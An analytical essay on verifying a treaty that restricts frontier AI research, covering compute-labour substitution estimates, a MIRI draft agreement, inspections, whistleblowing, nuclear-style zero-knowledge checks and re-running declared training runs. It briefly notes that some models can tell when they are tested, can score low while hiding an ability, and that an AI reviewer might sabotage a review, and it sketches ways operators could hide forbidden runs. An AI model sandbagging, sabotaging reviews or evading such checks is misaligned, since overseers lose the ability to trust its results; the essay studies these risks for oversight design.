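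The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. They contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, which is hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent estimate for OpenAI. They say that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. They also describe their robustness checks as supporting the main results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements.

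A few months before that paper, Tom Davidson answered an earlier version of the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considered whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. Critics had pointed to American manufacturing, where σ for labour and machinery is about 0.7. At that value, with equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited researchers could speed up AI progress only about sixfold. Davidson found a limit below tenfold implausible, given how much compute researchers could save by running smaller experiments and stopping them early. He thought σ was most likely between about 0.83 and 1.

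He also argued that better methods let the same chips run more experiments. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models. He considered the objection that only experiments near the frontier count. He replied that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments had shrunk over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress had not slowed. This is a good reply to the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model. It would be stronger if measured progress reflected only new discoveries. If much of that progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, discovery could have slowed without anyone noticing.

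Later work has not settled the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute. On that estimate, if σ is 1, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 26 per cent, while doubling the compute raises it by 59 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a σ of 0.61 from another model for substitution between research tasks, and leaves shortages of experimental compute out of the analysis.

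The companies could supply better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. It would be easier to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### What the answer means for inspectors

Suppose a laboratory with 200 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments falls under an agreement that bans its research. The government secretly continues the work with 100 chips, few enough to escape notice. It can keep the 200 researchers or expand to 2,000. The table applies the formula with a two-thirds weight on compute and sets research effort before the agreement at 100 per cent.

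| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Effort with 200 researchers | Effort with 2,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, all compute) | 20% | 174% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments) | 1% | 1% |

In the top row, the secret project would move faster than the original laboratory, and chip inspectors would find nothing. Their best chance of detecting it would be to notice that 2,000 specialists had stopped publishing. In the bottom row, the project would need roughly its original 10,000 chips to regain its old pace, and inspectors could probably find that many.

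Davidson's own range for σ, 0.83 to 1, implies that the cap would work fairly well at first, leaving the enlarged project with only 4 to 10 per cent of the original effort. His expectation of rapid progress assumes that researchers keep their chips, but here they lose 99 per cent of them. The project would recover some of the lost effort as its methods improved and its experiments needed less computing power. All these figures are also large extrapolations. Forethought notes that economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, and in the example it changes a thousandfold.

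AI systems could replace the extra researchers and would be easier to hide than 2,000 people, but they need chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A project with 100 hidden chips would have to divide them between running the AI systems and running their experiments.

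### Between an explosion and a calculation

Like a nuclear test, a large scaling test takes expensive equipment and reveals errors that theory missed, and a developer who skips it takes a serious risk. A laboratory with records of thousands of training runs can use them to predict how a new method will scale, much as American weapon designers check simulations against past explosions. A limit on experiments would therefore hold back newcomers, who lack such records, more than today's leading companies.

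An AI scaling test would be much harder for inspectors to detect than an underground nuclear test. Seismometers in other countries pick up an underground explosion within minutes, even if the tester denies it. A scaling test draws power and gives off heat like any other work in a data centre, so someone has to examine the chips or their records to identify it.

A nuclear test destroys the device, so the tester must build another to have a weapon, whereas a full training run produces the model itself, which its owner can copy the same day. Daley warns that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after it has finished provides information but no warning. Inspectors would therefore need to detect a dangerous method during its scaling tests, when it may be running on only a few hundred chips.

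Small experiments are closer to the computer studies that the IAEA could not rule out in Iraq. They fit in an ordinary office and look like many harmless projects. Researchers also learn more from them than from a bomb simulation, because they train a real model and measure how well it works. A method needs large tests only once. After one laboratory publishes the results, or an employee takes them to a competitor, others can adopt the method without repeating the experiments that inspectors might have seen.

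## Restricting AI research and watching the people and systems that do it

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as compute because inspectors would miss many of the experiments behind new methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary here. Checking such a ban would mostly mean watching the people who might break it.

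### What the draft would restrict

The draft has two versions. The broader one, *Article VIII*, lists five kinds of restricted research and appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. The version in Scher and colleagues' paper lists four.

| Subject | Website version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to the abilities of frontier models, or to the efficiency of developing or using AI | Only methods for general-purpose systems that significantly advance them towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute they need |
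| Distributed training | All of it, plus methods suited to consumer hardware | Only methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that aim to evade the compute limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All of it | No separate category, but the ban can extend to it |
| Making AI chips | Any advance | Any advance |
| Designing AI chips | Any faster or more efficient design | Any faster or more efficient design |

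The difference in wording matters for ordinary discoveries. If someone thought of packing short texts into one slot today, the website version would cover the idea because it makes training more efficient. The paper version would cover it only if halving the compute counts as a "dramatic" reduction. It probably does not, but three such methods could together cut the requirement eightfold.

An international technical body would divide restricted research into controlled and banned research. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the body review it. Banned research would have to stop, and states would promise not to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list is long because a company in one country might employ someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and the drafters wanted each state to be responsible for its part.

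A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would interpret these categories and revise them as the science changed. The emergency procedure for the compute limits would apply here too, so either the United States or China could veto a lasting change, and might well want to if its own laboratory had made the discovery that prompted it.

Adding a new method to the list would also advertise it. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped later bomb builders, and researchers who learned that the authorities had just banned a training method would similarly know where to look. The division could describe the method vaguely, but then honest researchers would not know what to avoid.

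### The people to watch

Article IX of the draft requires each state to have a domestic agency keep in touch with researchers who work close to the forbidden areas, penalise those who enter them, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The reporting channel is necessary because someone doing permitted work could come across a banned method.

States would not rely on one another's agencies, so the article also suggests international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, perhaps with an observer from the researcher's own government, and place permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. They could also monitor where people with relevant experience work. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, would have them track those people's whereabouts too.

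The number of people that restrictions on AI research would affect depends on who counts as a relevant researcher. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in publications about six leading models or model families and got 2,708. They also estimated that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The essential group may be much smaller. David Luan, who ran an Amazon laboratory working on general AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget. Broader definitions could include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, the million or so who work for the relevant chip companies, or the tens of millions who know the basics. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

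Numbers of that size are manageable. Suppose two inspectors spend one day a year on each researcher, and an inspector works 220 days a year. Watching 30,000 researchers would then take about 270 inspectors, fewer than the 300 that the consultants of 1946 expected one enrichment plant to need. Watching ten million people would take about 91,000 inspectors.

The smaller figure depends on the assumption that progress will keep coming from people with experience at the frontier. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI, and such researchers might not be on any list of people to monitor.

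### Twenty-eight ways to check

In his June 2026 paper, Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with its own data centres and professional security. An established AI company, known to the authorities and generally law-abiding, might continue research it should have stopped. Academics or others with few resources might carry on out of conviction, though he expects them to progress slowly unless they find a completely new approach.

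He then catalogued 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight concern secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five check what declared chips are used for, and three aim to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. By his own account, five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. In one of these, national leaders would announce that taking part in secret AI work is a serious offence, even for people following orders.

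Scher lists the mechanisms in each group by priority, but calls the ranking an informal assessment of costs and benefits. He did not test any of the mechanisms against people trying to hide research. The precedents for them come mostly from finance, chemical weapons and nuclear power, where inspectors look for something more tangible than a training method.

Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project, even one with too few chips for outsiders to notice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would cancel any secrecy agreement that prevents a report and offer asylum to informants and their families. It leaves out cash rewards, which states might regard as paying their citizens to defect.

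A project becomes more likely to leak as more people learn about it. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table assumes that q is 0.5 per cent, a value chosen only for illustration.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 50 | 22% |
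| 5 | 2.5% |

A government that hires 2,000 researchers to make up for a shortage of chips therefore runs a much higher risk of exposure than one that keeps 200. Such a government can reduce q by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them little. A lone academic, or a small group that believes in its work, would probably escape this check.

Inspectors can check what people say in interviews against other interviews and against records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Iraqi officials' vague answers in 1991 show how little an interview may yield when the government wants silence. An observer from the home state protects a researcher from mistreatment by foreign officials but makes a confession less likely. Polygraph tests are a doubtful remedy. The CIA requires them for all its staff, but, as Scher notes, scientists have not established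 that they are reliable for screening. Interviews are most useful with company staff, whom inspectors can identify and question separately. Inspectors cannot interview researchers whose names the state has withheld.

An international search warrant would give inspectors access to files, notebooks and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search could find direct evidence of banned work. In Scher's version, the warrant would be approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country had consented to. The precedent is again the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host may not refuse, but no state has ever demanded one.

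The MIRI draft has a similar procedure, which would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and require it to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but this would not stop anyone from sending files over a network. The paper version requires the agreement's governing council to approve inspections by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It requires a majority instead, but that would remove the veto only if the council had at least three members. Searches would therefore work better against academics and companies in cooperative countries than against either of the two governments most able to run a secret project.

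Auditors inside a company would see the work as it happened. They could notice that a team had changed its subject, or that an official project had more people than it needed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors know how a plant should run, whereas an auditor of AI research would have to recognise a new idea and judge whether it was forbidden. A capable auditor from a rival power would also learn the company's methods. Auditors would be most effective at established companies and would not see projects run elsewhere.

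Scher also lists cheaper checks. Companies could keep records for inspectors to request, or have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned work is happening. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks signed statements would be ineffective against a highly competent violator, although they would make it harder for managers to claim ignorance.

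Under pre-publication review, the authorities see a finished result before other researchers do. Its precedents are the American secrecy laws for nuclear information and patents. Review would mainly slow the spread of methods among people who obey the rules. A secret state project would not submit its results, and companies already keep many methods to themselves. Academics who defied the rule could put a paper online in minutes, but they would expose themselves by doing so. Scher proposes that inspectors watch for such papers, as the IAEA monitors the scientific literature on nuclear matters.

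Inspectors might also notice the effects of research they had missed. If compute and research are both restricted, new models should not get much better, so an unexplained improvement suggests someone has broken a rule. Scher would use such a result only as a reason to investigate, because models' abilities are hard to predict and some models can now tell when someone is testing them. A government could also keep its best model away from the testers.

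Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He expects automated checks of code and AI use to work best at declared organisations. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He is uncertain about the overall prospects and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

A ban would have some effect even without detection, because most researchers and investors avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a compute limit that now lasts 1.5 years would last 15 years or more. The gain would probably be smaller, because competing laboratories duplicate much of one another's work, so a tenth of the effort could produce more than a tenth of the progress. Scher calls the estimate speculative and says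 it depends on credible enforcement.

### Paying weapon scientists to stay at home

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, when many Soviet weapon scientists had lost their pay or their jobs. From 1994 it gave them grants for peaceful research, so they would not need to sell their skills to states such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

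The number of people involved was close to Scher's central figure for AI. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapon scientists worked in Soviet institutes when the country collapsed. In 2000, about 6,500 of them worked on projects that the United States funded through the two centres. They earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4.

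The centres monitored the projects reasonably well but knew much less about the people working on them. Three-quarters of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on American-funded projects that year, and the auditors had no right to ask what they did for the rest of the year. The State Department could not verify who had worked on weapons, so it relied on the scientists' governments. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry had never submitted a proposal, and the centres still could not reach their scientists.

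Judgements of the results vary. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reported that grants had reached more than 12,000 scientists and engineers. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, called the centre a success because it had kept thousands of weapon scientists at home, though many of them might have stayed anyway. GAO (2001) told Congress that such programmes had difficulty proving that they were preventing the spread of weapons knowledge.

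The best evidence that Western grants made scientists less willing to work in "rogue" states comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), a survey of about 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. One-fifth said they would consider working in such a state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, gives the figure as 12 per cent among those who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among those who had not. The difference is large, but the grants were not awarded at random, and scientists with good Western contacts may have been both more likely to win one and less willing to work in a rogue state. The science centre programme also paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes, so the survey left out many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

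A related US Department of Energy programme shows how easily such support can go to people it was not meant for. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so the programme was helping to preserve some of the institutes whose expertise had caused the worry.

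Russia announced its withdrawal from the science centre after foreign donors had spent about $1 billion, The Moscow Times (2011) reported. A scheme for AI researchers would also depend on the host government's consent, and would cost far more. Paying 30,000 researchers an assumed $300,000 each would cost $9 billion a year. Some of them could move to permitted AI work, which would reduce the cost, but they would keep their skills and stay close to the forbidden subjects.

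### Objections to a ban on research

Many objections start from how hard it is to define what is forbidden. Researchers often do not know what a result will be good for, and Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban. Supporters can answer that the Research Controls division would settle doubtful cases, much as American officials decide what counts as secret nuclear information. Researchers could also register their plans in advance, as they do for clinical trials, so that few would break the rule by accident.

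These procedures would help honest researchers but would not make a vague ban easy to verify. The 1946 consultants found it simpler to detect an operation that should not exist than to judge the purpose of a permitted one, and the same applies here. If a treaty banned all new training, inspectors would only have to distinguish training from running existing models, but if it banned only training that tested a significant improvement in method, they would have to understand the experiment.

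A broad ban, however, would block more of the useful work. The MIRI draft permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, and allows exceptions for safety evaluations and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI, but admit that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. Even a narrow ban would block some useful work, because a general method that makes models more capable can also make them better at medicine.

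The ban could also set back safety research. Some people hope that AI systems will produce a breakthrough in making AI safe (Fortune, 2026). Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to try, and they call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble. Someone who thinks the safety problem is fairly easy, or that only more capable systems can solve it, will consider the ban the greater risk.

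The consultants of 1946 already thought that attempts to confine human inquiry would fail. Scher and colleagues reply that scientists have accepted limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The MIRI draft goes further than scientists' voluntary limits on experiments, because it would have governments forbid people to teach or publish certain ideas. American courts have never settled whether the government may do that, even for the hydrogen bomb.

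Governments could also use the monitoring of tens of thousands of people against their critics. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement carries such a risk, but argue that unrestricted development is riskier because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see the surveillance as a certain harm accepted to avoid a speculative one. The proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and openness about their use, would be hardest to enforce in countries without independent courts.

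Finally, some states might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would deny AI chips to countries outside it, put pressure on them through sanctions and, as a last resort, authorise sabotage or military strikes. These measures are much better suited to a large data centre at a known location than to a dozen researchers working with a few hundred smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors. A government that mistook harmless work for a forbidden project could also start a war over it.

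### When AI systems do the research

Most of these checks depend on AI research being done by people, who have employers, colleagues and consciences. AI companies are trying to automate that research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune describes as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

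OpenAI judged its success by its own measurements. It also published a figure of 3.1 workdays for its AI agents, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote about 80 per cent of its code, and that people checking the code had become the bottleneck. In the same announcement, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development.

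A secret project therefore still needs some skilled people, but it may soon need fewer. In the whistleblower example, replacing 200 researchers with five people and a large number of AI agents would cut the yearly chance of a report from 63 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Interviews, employment records and searches of homes and offices would also lose much of their value. Scher concludes that once AI systems can do the research, compute will be the only necessary input left to watch.

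AI agents that do research are in one respect easier to monitor than human researchers, because their instructions, code and output all pass through chips as data that software can search for signs of banned work. Hardly anyone would object on the agent's behalf. Companies already scan for other dangerous uses of their models, although users sometimes disguise what they are doing. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder, and it could expose what millions of ordinary customers were writing.

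The scan would also have to cover nearly every cluster of chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher considers letting chips run only approved models, but notes that the nearest precedent, software locks on films and music, has a poor record. He also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training text and require low scores on tests of research skill. But a model can score low without showing an ability it has, and testers cannot currently prove that the ability is absent.

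Scher and colleagues wanted their agreement to take effect before AI models could do much to advance superintelligence through research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do so. OpenAI's claims a year later make that judgement harder to rely on, even allowing for the company's interest in impressing investors. If a state copied the weights of a capable research model before the agreement began, it could keep running the model on hidden chips, and inspectors would have no new training run to find.

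## Checking a training method without learning it

A state can tell the IAEA that it has 100 kg of plutonium without handing any of it over. But if a company told inspectors how it trains its models, an inspector from a rival country could use the method the following week. The declaration alone would be enough to copy a trick like packing short texts into one slot. A regime that demanded such declarations would spread the methods it was meant to control, and the companies with the most valuable methods would have the strongest reason to lie.

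Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between declaring chips and declaring what the chips do. A list of data centres is of little use to a competitor, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other even where their nuclear weapon bases were. A record of a training run contains weights, data and code, which are a company's main assets, so inspectors need a way to confirm statements about the run without seeing them. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads, because a close look at one can reveal its design.

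### Checking a warhead without seeing it

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, dealt with an easy version of the problem. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, the host covered the objects it carried to hide their shape, and the inspectors counted them. If the host said that one was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. They did not need to confirm that the others were real, because every warhead counted towards the host's limit and a fake would only have used up part of it.

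A treaty on destroying warheads would be harder to check, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors would have to confirm that each object was real, and the radiation that shows this also reveals details of the design. One answer is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object, compares the result with agreed values and shows only a green or a red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together, but no treaty has used them to authenticate warheads. The host must be sure the device does not leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure nobody has rigged it to show green.

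In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret, and they explained it with marbles. Suppose a host has two cups with 40 marbles each and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing them. In private, she puts 60 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in both. He now knows that the cups matched, but he cannot work out how many marbles they held because he never saw how many were already in the buckets.

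If the cups held 40 and 35, the host could try to hide the difference by preparing buckets with 60 and 65. But the inspector might pair them the other way round, and would then count 105 and 95. The host would avoid detection half the time in one round, but less than once in a thousand times over ten rounds with fresh buckets. Computer scientists call such a procedure a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspector learns only that a statement is true.

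For warheads, a radiation image replaces the marbles. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes a version in which the host first exposes film to a negative image of the object. Radiation passing through the object then adds the positive image, and if the two match, the film comes out flat grey. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a demonstration of the principle on ordinary metal objects. The method shows only that two objects match, so inspectors would still need one warhead they knew to be real, perhaps from a deployed missile they had picked at random.

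Similar mathematics can protect records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents warhead-tracking software in which each state commits to its secret records by giving the other side a hash of them. The other side can't read the records from the hash, but the state can no longer change them without being detected. The state can then prove that the records comply with a limit. The software combines hash functions so that neither side has to rely on the other's.

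| Method | What the inspector learns | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Covers over warheads | The number of objects on a missile | Used under New START |
| Information barrier | Yes or no on agreed properties | Prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Whether two objects match | Laboratory demonstration |
| Committed warhead records | Whether secret records comply with a limit | Software prototype and simulation |

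An AI company could try to hide a forbidden training run by claiming that its chips had been used for an innocent run that never took place, much as a state could hand over dummy warheads. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that declared runs were genuine.

### Re-running part of a declared run

Most proposals for checking a training method without learning it go back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). His scheme, combined with the trusted facility that Baker and colleagues describe, would work as follows.

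1. At random moments during training, software built into the chips saves a hash of the weights in their memory.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the code and settings, the training data and copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. It gives the inspector hashes of these before it knows which parts she will check.
3. The inspector picks some chips at random, reads the saved hashes and asks the operator which transcript accounts for each of them.
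4. She then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Computers in the trusted facility start from the earlier one, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and test whether they arrive at the later one.
5. The facility releases only the result.

The test has to allow for small differences, because chips do not repeat a long calculation exactly. The test works because the final weights depend on every batch of data and every setting, so an invented history is very unlikely to produce those weights by chance.

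Checking a sample takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the operator has falsified 100 of them. An inspector who re-runs 20 random segments, using 2 per cent of the original computation, has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 10 are false, her chance falls to 18 per cent, and re-running 100 segments would raise it only to 65 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for exposing a largely invented run but often misses a small change.

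The facility in step 4 is the counterpart of an information barrier. The inspector's side supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the answer. The operator's side controls the room they are in, blocks radio signals and checks people on their way out, so that only a few agreed bits of information leave. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

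Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the scheme would need. With ten million chips in the world, a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so it would be about 2,300 at 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's draft treaty sets its ban. It would rise further as better training methods made smaller runs dangerous.

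A successful check shows that the operator trained the declared model with the declared code and data, and that the run accounts for a certain amount of computing. It does not show whether the method was new, because the facility would reproduce a new method as faithfully as an old one.

### Six layers

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described a larger verification scheme that included re-running. They divided verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there were no hidden data centres. They described six layers, each of which could in principle perform all four tasks on its own.

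| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records made by the chips themselves | Nobody can repair most design flaws after manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices that log data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, together with re-running | Imprecise, and needs a trusted facility |
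| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors are used for bookkeeping similar to the plutonium balance. Suppose a data centre ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and verified training runs account for 850,000 of them. The missing 50,000 chip-days are under 6 per cent of the total, but at 40 per cent of rated speed they amount to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a run above the limit in MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues therefore consider off-chip methods most suitable where a fairly small undeclared share does not matter much.

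A secret method can also distort the balance. To convert a declared run into chip-days, inspectors must assume how efficiently the operator used its chips. If an unknown trick lets the chips finish the work in 80 per cent of the assumed time, the operator has a fifth of its chip-days to spare while its records appear to account for all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the trick might show up as an unusual pattern of power use. If it did not, inspectors would need to know something about the operator's methods to count its computing correctly.

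### Is the method new?

Scher proposes looking for new methods directly as one way to enforce a ban on research. Operators of monitored clusters would submit their training code, and reviewers would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A hidden project could still make a discovery with a few chips, but it would eventually want a large cluster to exploit the discovery, and most large clusters would be monitored. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read the code and report only a finding, such as that the code contains a novel training algorithm.

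Reviewers would need some record of what was already known. Scher does not propose a list of approved training methods (he considers approved lists only for finished models), but it is the obvious tool, and an example shows how it would perform. An optimizer is the part of the training code that decides how to change the weights after each batch of data. The simplest one is gradient descent,

new weights = old weights − ηg

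where g, the gradient, shows how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. A widely used optimizer called Adam instead keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the step for each weight. Suppose the approved list contains these two and a company submits code with a different rule.

Baker and colleagues describe a check that the code has the structure of real training, in which each update adds a fairly simple function of the present and past gradients to the weights. Gradient descent and Adam both pass. The check is meant to expose code that only pretends to train, so the unlisted optimizer and most optimizers anyone is likely to invent would also pass, and the check can't show whether a method is new.

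Comparing the code with the list has the opposite fault.

| Submitted code | Does it match the list exactly? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, rewritten for another type of chip | No | No |
| Adam, with averages over a longer period | No | Probably not |
| Adam, storing its averages less precisely | No | A little, because it needs less memory |
| A new rule that halves the compute needed | No | Yes |
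| Adam, at a scale nobody has tried | Yes | Possibly |

An exact comparison flags all of the first four rows, although only one contains a substantial advance. It passes the last row, even though a familiar method can become more valuable at larger scales, as the transformer did. A looser comparison would accept the harmless variants, but someone would have to decide how much a rule may differ from Adam before it counts as a different rule.

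Inspectors could instead judge the optimizer by its effect. The trusted facility would train small models with the new rule and with Adam, and raise an alarm if the new rule cut the compute needed by more than, say, a factor of 1.5. A gain of 1.2 would raise no alarm, but it would reach about 16 with ten thousand times more compute if it grew with scale as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. To detect that growth, inspectors would have to run the scaling tests the ban was meant to prevent, and they would learn which secret methods were worth having.

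A treaty could avoid these judgements by allowing only methods in use before a certain date, whatever their effect. The 1946 consultants preferred simple rules of this kind. Companies would not have to reveal their existing secret methods. They could deposit hashes of their code on that date, and the trusted facility could later confirm that they were still running the same code. But any edit changes the hash, so a company that fixed a bug or adapted its code for new chips would need a fresh review. The rule would also suit ordinary research poorly. *SciCheck* (2026), which proposes a way to verify scientific training runs, points out that some researchers search for the best training procedure as part of their work, so a checking system cannot require them to choose it in advance.

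False alarms would also undermine secrecy. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 training runs a year, of which 10 use a forbidden method. An automated reviewer that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 59 runs, about 50 of them wrongly. Scher would bring in human reviewers only when necessary, but here they would read the private code for about 50 permitted runs a year to catch nine forbidden ones.

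AI reviewers could take over some of this work. Baker and colleagues note that an AI system's memory, unlike a human inspector's, can be wiped after a review, though they consider it unclear when such systems will be reliable enough. Scher adds that both sides would need to know that nobody had tricked the reviewer and that it was not sabotaging the review.

Even a perfect reviewer would reveal something, because a government told that a rival's code contains an important new algorithm would know there is something to look for.

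### What exists so far

Work on checking training runs has advanced since 2023, mostly for purposes other than treaties. The most developed prototype among the recent papers, from *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), is meant to let researchers prove what data they trained on. The software records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random 1 per cent of the updates. On language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, it made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. It caught nearly all tampering with training data on the scale that other researchers have found harmful.

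Their system can also keep the training technique private, so it comes close to checking a method without learning it. It confirms that the operator followed the procedure it had committed to, but an inspector who never sees the procedure still cannot tell whether it is new. The guarantee also depends on the trainer being unable to forge or alter a small program running on its own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but it is harder to accept for a government with a professional hacking service. The biggest model in the test was also less than 1/300 the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion adjustable values.

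Full zero-knowledge proofs of training would require less trust, but Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow to be practical. They cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million adjustable values. Their references also include a 2026 paper whose title claims that such verification is possible for frontier training.

Other prototypes solve easier problems. *OVIG* (2026) follows the sequence of commitment, random selection and re-running, and the company that did the training is paid only if every sampled part passes. But the customer publishes the whole training procedure at the start, so there is no secret method to protect. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed records of training, but so far only for small models that classify images or analyse tables.

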